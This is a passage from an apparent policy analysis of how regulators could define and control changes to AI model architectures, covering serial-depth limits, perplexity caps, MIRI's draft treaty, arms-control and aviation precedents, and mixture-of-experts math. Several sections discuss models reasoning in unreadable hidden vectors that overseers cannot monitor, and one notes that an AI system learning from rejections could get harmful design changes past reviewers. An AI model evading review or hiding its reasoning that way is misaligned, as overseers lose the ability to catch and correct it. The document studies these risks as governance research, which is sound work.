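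The opposite error is more serious for a rule meant to keep reasoning readable. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish, its opaque serial depth stays the same, so the rule would miss the change. Redwood Research deliberately left legibility out of the measure because nobody can tell before training how legible the reasoning will remain. It considered requiring the text to stay legible but, on balance, weakly opposed the idea. Such a requirement would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, and it might then stop reflecting what the model was computing.

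Depth also limits only the length of a chain of hidden computation, and models can differ in how much they accomplish within the same limit. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that had become better at predicting text in pre-training could also reason better without writing anything. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could give models more control over what they wrote in their reasoning. Of all these changes, a depth limit would restrict only some of the architectural ones.

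Opaque serial depth also does not measure the total hidden computation across a group of models. If a model already reasons in hidden vectors for a very long time, letting many copies exchange those vectors adds little to the depth but greatly increases the total. Redwood Research proposes tracking that total separately.

### A text-diffusion model with two depths

People disagree about which steps are readable in Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, a text-diffusion model. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it carries over the current draft and, for each position, a vector that blends the embeddings of all the tokens it is considering, weighted by their probabilities.

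DiffusionGemma uses the same base transformer as an ordinary Gemma 4 model, so an inspector who looked only at the stack of layers might class the two together. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use "architecture" to mean the whole computation that produces an answer, including the repeated revisions. The two designs differ under that definition, but the size of the difference depends on the blended vectors.

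DiffusionGemma has an opaque serial depth of 608,016 if the states between revisions are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the ordinary model's 21,235. All three depths are upper bounds from the automatic program, which also counts a sorting step that adds no real depth. The highest assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make that figure about a third as large.

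Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carried anything beyond a few likely words. They altered each vector so that only the most probable tokens kept their individual weights and the rest became a uniform background. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests held up when they kept only the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. They then examined the surviving tokens on 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the surviving tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near that position, even at the first revision. With the top-eight rule, many of the surviving tokens looked like noise, and the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

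This is decent evidence for the lower figure, though Engels and colleagues call their argument "not airtight". They also don't know whether the result comes from the design or from the way Google DeepMind trained this model. A developer could build the result into the design by releasing a version that passes on only the likely tokens. That wouldn't satisfy Redwood Research, which classes DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model and counts any blend of tokens as unreadable. Under a limit of twice the ordinary model's depth, DiffusionGemma would be legal by the lower figure and far over the limit by the higher one. Engels and colleagues needed the trained model to make their case, so an authority that accepted such evidence could no longer decide whether a model was legal before it was trained.

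## Limiting outcomes, or all capability research, instead of architecture

Some people would write rules that don't require anyone to inspect a design and decide whether, for example, a new router counts as architecture. Such a rule could limit only the results and let developers build whatever they like, or it could restrict every method that makes frontier models better, including both design and training.

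### Judging whether people can oversee the finished model

Under Hubinger's proposal of August 2026, AI companies would agree to use a model internally only if their overseers, using whatever tools they rely on in practice, could still catch the model attempting serious harm. The rule would apply regardless of how a company had designed or trained the model.

Hubinger thinks unreadable reasoning is bad almost entirely because it makes models harder to oversee. Some researchers expect interpretability tools, which read a model's internal vectors, to make up for the loss of written reasoning. If they are right, they should be able to show it on the finished model, and the rule would let them go ahead. Otherwise, the model would fail, and the company could improve its tools or undo the change that caused the problem. Hubinger therefore hoped both sides could accept the same commitment.

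A rule like this would cover a case that a limit on opaque serial depth misses. If reinforcement learning turned a model's written reasoning into gibberish, overseers would lose much of what they rely on, and the model might fail the rule's test. The rule would also not need an exemption for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's long but harmless normalization procedure.

It could also stop a developer who had made no unusual changes. One participant in the discussion pointed out that models already do a lot of reasoning without writing it down, and would probably get better at it with scale alone. The proposal is therefore partly a cap on capability, and the cap rises as oversight improves. The participant considered this an advantage.

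A limit on outcomes depends on the test used to enforce it. Hubinger expected the hardest question to be how much effort testers must put into drawing out a model's abilities. If they put in too little, a dangerous model passes, but if they put in too much, almost no future model would pass. Another participant wanted a commitment on architecture partly because of disputes over how much effort is enough. That participant also suggested a weaker version of the testing rule, in which companies publish their results and an outside party checks the methods, but no model has to reach a passing score. Companies would have less reason to game the tests and could include ones too unreliable to decide whether a model passes, but publication alone would not stop any model.

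### A shared limit on pre-training loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested a more measurable outcome. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training.

Suppose the text begins "The keys to the cabinet" and continues "are on the". A model gives "are" a probability of 1/4, then "on" 1/8, then "the" 1/2. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity undoes the logarithm:

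$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

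Pachocki thinks this number tracks general intelligence because most other techniques in modern AI only use what a model learned by predicting text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which Pachocki writes that a measure based on perplexity would work no matter how much AI systems had automated development. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

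In the opening example, a limit of this kind would treat the successor's new router and new optimizer alike. Either could lower the loss, and the limit would apply only to the total improvement. It could also take effect earlier than Hubinger's test, because a developer can measure loss during pre-training and stop the run.

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not specify where the first limit should be or when it should start. But Pachocki wrote that he expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.68 to 0.7. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest.

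How soon such a limit would bind depends on which of two trends continues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. OpenAI had measured these on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

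### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their ability to solve science problems and write code.

He illustrated this with OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

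The table applies two invented limits to these models, one that forbids a loss below 0.89 and one that forbids an index score above 140.

| Model | Loss | Index score | Loss limit of 0.89 | Index limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Blocked | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed | Blocked |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Allowed | Blocked |

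No model is blocked under both measures. Anyone who writes an outcome-based rule has to choose a measure, and the choice can reverse which models are legal.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pre-training alone to push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely than pre-training to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make models less safe at a given level of ability.

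His remaining objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss gets worse but the model stays as capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives a deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains them, but it could be arbitrarily capable. An auditor would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

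Comparing companies is a separate problem. Kaplan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, and their tokenizers also divide text differently. A shared test could remove much of the inconsistency. Ivanov adjusted for the tokenizer and scored open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and the choice of data hardly changed the main result. Testing secret models would require giving outsiders access, and Kaplan suggests placing independent auditors inside the companies.

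He would replace the single limit with several measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether oversight still works, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two mainly disagree about how much weight to give loss.

### How much a loss limit would slow

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 that predicts each model's score on the Epoch index from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) did not depend on better perplexity.

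If this carries over to the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't confident that it does, particularly if companies respond to the limit by putting all their effort into post-training. He adds that halving the speed may be worthwhile, and could even be the right amount.

OpenAI's history suggests that the share can be much higher. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have stopped very little of that progress. Pre-training has improved quickly since then, so a limit would restrict more now than it would have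 in 2024.

These figures are also evidence against a rule on vetted architectures if its purpose is to slow capability progress. o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. If the public index and Anthropic's version have similar scales, that is nearly a year of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Epoch measures at the frontier. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which is part of the training recipe, so a rule that restricted only the design would not have prevented it.

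Limits on outcomes also leave research unrestricted. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats Anthropic's warning that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman similarly objects to any limit on what trained models can do. He argues that methods would keep improving under the limit, so progress could jump when the limit ended, for instance because a rival country had stolen the methods. He would restrict AI research itself.

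### Restricting every improvement to frontier methods

The broadest restriction on capability research is in the draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that seeks an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Under *Article VIII*, restricted research includes any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would make the models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop or use.

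*Article II*, which contains the definitions, lists architectures among these methods, together with optimizers, tokenizers, data curation and generation, ways of dividing training among many chips, and training algorithms. It also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. A "training run" is any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, from pre-training to reinforcement learning and curriculum training (training on material in a planned order). All further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, which the article also covers, so a developer could not get around the rules by converting an old model to a new design.

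The restrictions are this broad because progress in one part of AI development can make up for a limit on another. The treaty also limits the scale of training, measured in computing operations. If methods keep improving, the same number of operations produces a stronger model every year, and the limit restricts less. One stated purpose of Article VIII is to protect the treaty's other measures, so it also restricts training methods suited to consumer hardware or widely scattered computers, as well as research on better AI chips and on approaches to AI beyond machine learning.

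Evidence from Anthropic supports this reasoning. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outsiders had assumed far more, so a limit on computing power based on their estimates would have been too loose to stop these models. Kaplan describes the same kind of substitution in his warning about reinforcement learning, in which companies move their effort from the restricted stage of training to the unrestricted one.

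Some restricted research would be "controlled", meaning that governments would monitor it and make it available to an international agency for review. The rest would be banned, as would funding, teaching or publishing it. The new router and optimizer in the opening example would both be restricted if they improved the successor, without anyone having to decide which of them was architecture.

### Where a broad restriction still needs a line

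The longer context is harder to classify. Article II excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. If the developer extends the context by changing one number in a settings file, without changing any weights, the exclusion seems to apply. But the list includes architectures, so it seems to apply too if the context setting is part of the architecture. The draft has no rule for which prevails, so an official would still need to know what an architecture is, at least for changes made without training.

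The word "improvement" causes more trouble. A rule against improvements would presumably restrict the change in normalization between the first OLMo models and OLMo 2, though few people would consider that change dangerous. Often nobody knows whether a change is an improvement until somebody tries it, and the answer can depend on the rest of the design, as Bertsch and colleagues found with sliding windows. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar optimizer in a company's code can tell that it is new but can't tell from the code alone whether it works better.

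The treaty would leave such questions to a division of the international agency, with power to interpret and change the categories. Other proposals reduce the number of questions by measuring how much capability research a company does instead of ruling on each method. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose capping the computing power that companies use for capability research. Each company would log all its computing work, including the chip-hours and details such as the model involved, and then calculate how much of the total went to capability research. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

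A cap would still need a definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest solution is to count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies spend the rest of their computing on safety and on serving outside users. But they think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. If disputes became too common, they would consider removing the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

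They also treat activities that need little computing as negligible. This is sensible for a cap on total computing, but a small experiment that led to a much better design would barely count toward it. The company would still need computing power to train a large model with that design, and the cap would slow that step.

A deployment lag would require even less classification. A company could use only models at least, say, six months old for its AI research, regardless of how it built them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar waiting period after each new model that advances the frontier, according to Faisal. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more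 effect over the long term.

Neither a cap nor a lag would keep a model's reasoning readable. A company could spend its whole permitted share of computing on a model that reasons in hidden vectors, wait out the lag, and comply with both rules.

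## Deciding case by case which changes need new approval

Unlike caps and lags, the fourth position, change control, regulates a model's design. Officials decide case by case which changes to an approved design need new approval. The definition of an architecture can stay rough because these officials settle doubtful cases.

### Bodies that could rule on each change

MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed version of this for AI. A fuller text of the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a technical body that keeps a whitelist of approved AI techniques. Anyone planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would submit the code and data beforehand. Inspectors from the United States and China would check that the code uses only listed techniques, and both countries'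 inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. Larger runs would be illegal, and smaller ones would need no permission.

The body's Research Controls division would handle disputes about the boundaries of restricted research. It would answer questions from researchers, companies and governments, decide which restricted research is banned and which is only monitored, and redraw either boundary when conditions change. Scher and colleagues compare it to the US agency that makes everyday decisions about which nuclear information is secret.

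The division's decisions would not be final. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundary of restricted research immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. An emergency restriction on a new design would therefore last beyond 30 days only if both governments agreed, and a government might refuse if one of its own companies had discovered the design.

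The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies less on officials. The United States and China would open all their AI research to each other. If either objected to a project, they would discuss it and could jointly prohibit it. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at the evaluation group METR, argues that this openness would reduce the need to specify every edge case, because researchers at rival companies could point out a design that broke the spirit of a vague rule.

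METR's experience shows why full transparency would help. For a recent report on risks at AI companies, METR could ask the four participating companies whether their models had architectures that reason in neuralese, and all four said they did not. It could not ask them to describe their training in detail. An authority with the same limits would rule only on the changes it had thought to ask about. But with full transparency, companies would lose their trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead. The author thinks a more limited system of outside audits is more likely.

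Neither proposal provides a test for when a change is large enough to matter. Regulators and negotiators in other fields have had to write one.

### A 5% tolerance and the SS-25

The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 let the United States and the Soviet Union each test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. The treaty text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defines a new type by comparison with missiles that had flown by May 1, 1979. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages, if any stage used a different type of propellant (liquid or solid), or if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the decoys and the equipment that releases them.

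This is a structural definition much like level 2, except that each dimension could vary slightly within a permitted range. The stages and propellant had to match exactly.

The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 missile as its new type. In February 1983 it began testing another missile, the SS-25, which it described as a permitted update of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the US arms control agency estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. The Soviet chief of staff replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's. American estimates also varied. According to another press report, *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, the administration believed that the SS-13 carried half as much as the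 SS-25, which would make the increase 100%.

Moscow didn't disclose the specifications. American analysts had to infer them by watching test flights and intercepting the data that missiles radioed to the ground, much of which the Soviets encrypted. The treaty sent ambiguous cases to a joint commission that could only discuss them. The US defense secretary called the SS-25 an "unquestionable violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* reported. The Federation of American Scientists had judged in 1984 that few, if any, of the alleged Soviet violations of arms treaties could be proved. In 1986 Reagan stopped observing SALT II, which the Senate had never ratified. His *National Security Decision Directive 260* gave a pattern of Soviet violations as the main reason and listed the breach of the "new type" limit among them.

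Designers can plan changes that stay just within a tolerance. A missile 4.9% longer than an old one, for example, still counted as old. But the actual dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union was over measurements, including those of a missile from the 1960s. The START treaty of 1991 dealt with this partly by letting each side weigh the other's missiles when the claim that a missile was new depended on its launch weight. It also changed the thresholds.

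| Feature | New type under SALT II | New type under START |
|---|---|---|
| Stages or propellant | Any difference | Any difference |
| Length | Over 5% | At least 10%, for the missile or its first stage |
| Diameter | Over 5% | At least 5%, first stage |
| Launch weight | Over 5% | At least 10% |
| Throw-weight | Over 5% | At least 21% more, with a 5% change in first-stage length |

Under START, a country could gain by having a missile classed as new, because an old type kept the warhead count already assigned to it. According to an analysis of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website, the thresholds were meant to require substantial engineering and testing before a country could claim a new type. The throw-weight figure was also a political bargain. Edward Rowny, a former US arms negotiator, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the definition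 of a new type was the last open issue, which Bush and Gorbachev settled around a luncheon in July 1991.

Measurement should be easier for AI models, if the inspector can see the code. A configuration file gives the exact width and number of layers, so an authority could record them at approval and allow changes of up to 5% either way. But a tolerance doesn't help with the new router in the opening example, because one routing method isn't a certain percentage larger than another.

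### "Significant" changes and the 737 MAX

US aviation law relies on judgment. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate, the approval for an aircraft's design, only if a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again. Among smaller changes, "significant" ones generally have to meet the latest safety standards, and the rest can meet older ones.

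The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the current test because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more aircraft with multiple changes to old ones (FAA, 2000). The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) adds that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product. Model architectures would have the same problem. If each approved change became the new baseline, fifteen successive 5% increases would more than double a model's width. SALT II avoided this by fixing the baseline at one date. The aviation rule instead requires officials to consider each change together with all previous relevant ones (eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations).

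A change is automatically significant if it does not retain the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how such a test can fail. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In 2017 the FAA approved the MAX as a derivative by amending a certificate first issued in 1967. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA staff who had reviewed the earlier version did not learn of the increase. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed,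 killing 346 people.

Boeing had strong reasons to want a derivative, because certifying a new type would have taken longer and airlines wanted pilots to move from older 737s without simulator training. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In 2019, an international panel of regulators found that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel recommended that officials assess changes in the context of the whole aircraft.

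The MAX's derivative status alone does not explain why the review missed the flaw in MCAS. A review for a new certificate could have missed it too if Boeing had described MCAS in the same way. The FAA let the MAX fly again in 2020 with revised software, and it was still certified as a derivative. The case is better evidence that case-by-case review depends on what applicants disclose, and that applicants will press for the classification that costs them least.

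The wording is also still unsettled 26 years after the rule. Committee recommendations in FAA (2026) would revise the definition of "principles of construction", clarify "general configuration" and add a definition of "substantial change" to the agency's guidance.

The criterion about assumptions seems the most useful for AI. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct an unwanted MCAS activation, but the crews of both flights struggled to do so amid several other warnings. An approval for a model architecture could list the assumptions it relies on, such as that long reasoning has to pass through readable tokens. A new router would usually not affect that assumption, but a loop that returned hidden vectors to the lower layers would break it, even if the loop used only approved components. The authority would have to write the assumptions down at the first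 approval, or later officials would have nothing to check a change against.

### Changes approved in advance

In the US, the maker of a medical device ordinarily needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that often retrains its AI software could therefore need repeated reviews. In 2022 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve planned changes together with the device, and the agency finalized its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

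Suppose a hospital monitor uses AI to warn that a patient is deteriorating. The approved plan might let the maker retrain the AI on new patient data if the new version still catches at least 95% of emergencies and gives no more false alarms than before. If the retrained model could also predict emergencies an hour ahead, selling it for that purpose would need a new review. The plan works because the maker can compare the warnings with what happened to the patients.

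MIRI's draft has a similar provision. The technical body would approve a set of small modifications before a training run, and the developer would report any it made. An approval for an architecture could go further by setting a limit on opaque serial depth. For the 60-layer design, which has a depth of 5,160, an authority might allow any combination of width, layers and context that kept the depth, counted the same way, below 6,000. Making the context eight times as long would raise the depth to 5,340, so the developer would not need to apply again.

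Such a range is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on. A reviewer can determine a model's depth from its code, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether people can still oversee the model. A plan for changes that might affect oversight would need tests on the trained model, which would raise the same disputes over testing as Hubinger's proposal.

### One-third of the original training compute

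The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a number to decide when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with legal duties for the modification. The usual test is whether

$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where *C* is the computing used for training. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the line is at 10²⁵. When the modifier doesn't know the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

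An auditor can check a threshold for additional training compute against computing logs without deciding what an architecture is. But the amount of training is a poor guide to how much a design has changed. A developer could replace a model's attention layers using 2% of the original compute and stay far below the threshold, while continuing ordinary training for 40% of the original compute would cross it without changing the architecture. The rule also needs to add up successive changes, because three rounds of 30% would each fall below the threshold although they total 90%.

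This is a reason not to use the threshold in a rule on vetted architectures, particularly if converting a trained model to another design takes little compute. It isn't much of a criticism of the Commission, which needed to divide legal duties between companies, not to detect new designs.

### When AI systems write the applications

Case-by-case review works only if changes arrive slowly enough for people to examine them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development, and they expect these small numbers to make research restrictions easier to verify. But if each of the 5,000 submitted one change a month, an authority would receive 60,000 applications a year, compared with the 50 to 150 suggested by the number of new entries in Hugging Face's library. If AI systems also proposed designs,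 the number of staff would no longer limit the number of applications.

A computing threshold limits the number of runs that need approval. If only runs above 10²² operations need it, a company with 10²⁵ operations a year for such runs can make at most 1,000 of them, however many designs its AI systems generate. The systems could still test thousands of designs below the threshold and submit only the best, so reviewers wouldn't see the search that produced it.

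More applications also give reviewers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 1% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent. If a system submits 100 different harmful changes, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A system that learned from rejections could get harmful changes approved more often, even if nobody intended it to evade review. The authority could limit the number of applications, or treat a revised application as a continuation of the rejected one.

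Changes that were approved separately may not be safe together. The effect of one can depend on another, as with sliding windows and shared key-value heads, and ten approved changes form 45 pairs. The authority would have to review the whole design as well as its parts, as the panel recommended for aircraft.

The authority could use AI systems to help screen the volume of applications. But a screening model similar to the one proposing the changes might overlook the same problems, so the authority would need to test the screening model on designs with known faults and have people examine a random sample of the applications it passed.

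The rule must also specify what happens when reviewers fall behind. If a change becomes legal after, say, 60 days without an answer, a company can get changes through by submitting more than the authority can read. MIRI's draft requires written approval before training starts, so a backlog would stop the work instead. Developers could then use only the designs and ranges the authority had already approved.

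## Mixture-of-experts: does splitting a network into experts make a new architecture?

Mixture-of-experts, the routed design in the opening example, would probably be one of the first an authority had to classify. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant architecture for the most capable language models. The design changes only the transformer's feed-forward networks.

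### How a router chooses experts

In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, every token in a layer passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has *N* separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks *k* of them for each token. The idea took roughly its present form in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which describes models with up to thousands of experts, only a handful of which ran for each example.

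For a token with vector *x*, a typical layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies *x* by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. A softmax, the same exponentiate-and-divide step that attention uses, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.
3. The router keeps the *k* experts with the largest weights.
4. Those experts process *x*, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

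$$y=\sum_{e\in \text{top-}k} p_e\,f_e(x)$$

Here *f* is an expert's feed-forward network and *p* is its weight. If four experts get weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and *k* is 2, the output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. Some designs rescale the two weights to sum to one, and some add shared experts that every token uses.

The purpose is to store more without computing more. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, distinguish total from active parameters:

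$$P_{\text{total}}=P_{\text{always}}+N\,P_{\text{expert}},\qquad P_{\text{active}}=P_{\text{always}}+k\,P_{\text{expert}}$$

The first term covers attention, embeddings and everything else that every token uses. Adding experts raises the total number of parameters but not the computation per token, except for the small amount added by a larger router. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time.

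### A dense layer is already a mixture

A dense feed-forward layer consists of *h* neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its input weights *u*, applies a nonlinear function φ, and scales its vector of output weights *v* by the result. The layer adds up these contributions. No neuron's contribution depends on another's, so a programmer can divide the neurons into blocks, sum each block, and then sum the blocks:

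$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{h} v_j\,\varphi(u_j\cdot x)=\sum_{b=1}^{N}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in B_b} v_j\,\varphi(u_j\cdot x)\Bigr)=\sum_{b=1}^{N}E_b(x)$$

Each inner sum is an expert, since an expert is just a small feed-forward network. The two sides are equal for every input because only the order of addition changes.

Take four neurons, an input of (2, 1), and a function φ that turns negative numbers into zero.

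| Neuron | Input weights | After φ | Output weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

The dense layer's output is (4, 4). We can split it into expert A, made of neurons 1 and 2, and expert B, made of neurons 3 and 4. A outputs (2, 3) and B outputs (2, 1), which again sum to (4, 4). A router with an all-zero matrix would give each expert a weight of 1/2, and doubling the output weights would cancel that factor. Any dense layer is therefore exactly a mixture of experts in which every expert is switched on and the router ignores its input.

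In *MLPMoE*, Novikov (2025) cut every feed-forward layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into 16 blocks without any training. Perplexity on a small test text went from 1.0908 to 1.0906, a difference Novikov attributes to noise. The model also ran about 27% slower, since it still computed every block. Engineers have long split layers the same way to spread them over several chips, each of which computes one block. A rule that treated the split as a new architecture would also cover a dense model split this way across chips.

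The identity can also lead an inspector who compares component lists to count one function as two designs. Tao and colleagues point out, for example, that several shared experts without weights of their own are mathematically one wider shared expert.

The identity doesn't cover selection. Skipping expert B changes nothing for an input of (1, 1), because neurons 3 and 4 both produce zero, but for (2, 1) it changes the output from (4, 4) to (2, 3). A mixture that leaves experts out computes a different function from the dense layer, and so does one that weights its experts differently from token to token. When Kim and colleagues joined experts into a dense layer, they could preserve each expert's internal computation exactly, but no fixed scale could reproduce weights that change with the token. If a structural rule draws a line here, it should be at the router's choice, not the number of blocks.

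### Copying a layer into experts

There are two ways to turn a trained dense model into a mixture that does select. In sparse upcycling, which Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Sparse Upcycling*, a developer copies the trained feed-forward network into every expert, adds an untrained router and continues training. Because the experts start out identical, the converted model initially computes the same function as the dense one whichever experts the router picks, as long as the chosen weights sum to one. The experts diverge later because they receive different tokens. Komatsuzaki and colleagues used about half as much compute for the continued training as for the original pre-training, and the resulting models clearly outperformed the dense ones.

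In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia converted a dense model into mixtures of experts with much less training than the original model took. They started from Nemotron-4 15B, which had been pre-trained on 8 trillion tokens. They trained it on another trillion tokens as a dense model, and trained two converted versions on the same trillion.

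One version had eight full-size experts and used two for each token, which takes more computation than the dense model. The other took about the same computation as the dense model. To build it, He and colleagues cut each layer into eight blocks and made eight copies of each block, giving 64 small experts, of which eight are used for each token. This matches the dense layer at the start only if the router picks exactly one copy of every block. They therefore put the copies of each block in a group and gave all eight groups the same initial router weights. Matching copies in different groups then got the same score, so the eight highest-scoring experts included one from each group.

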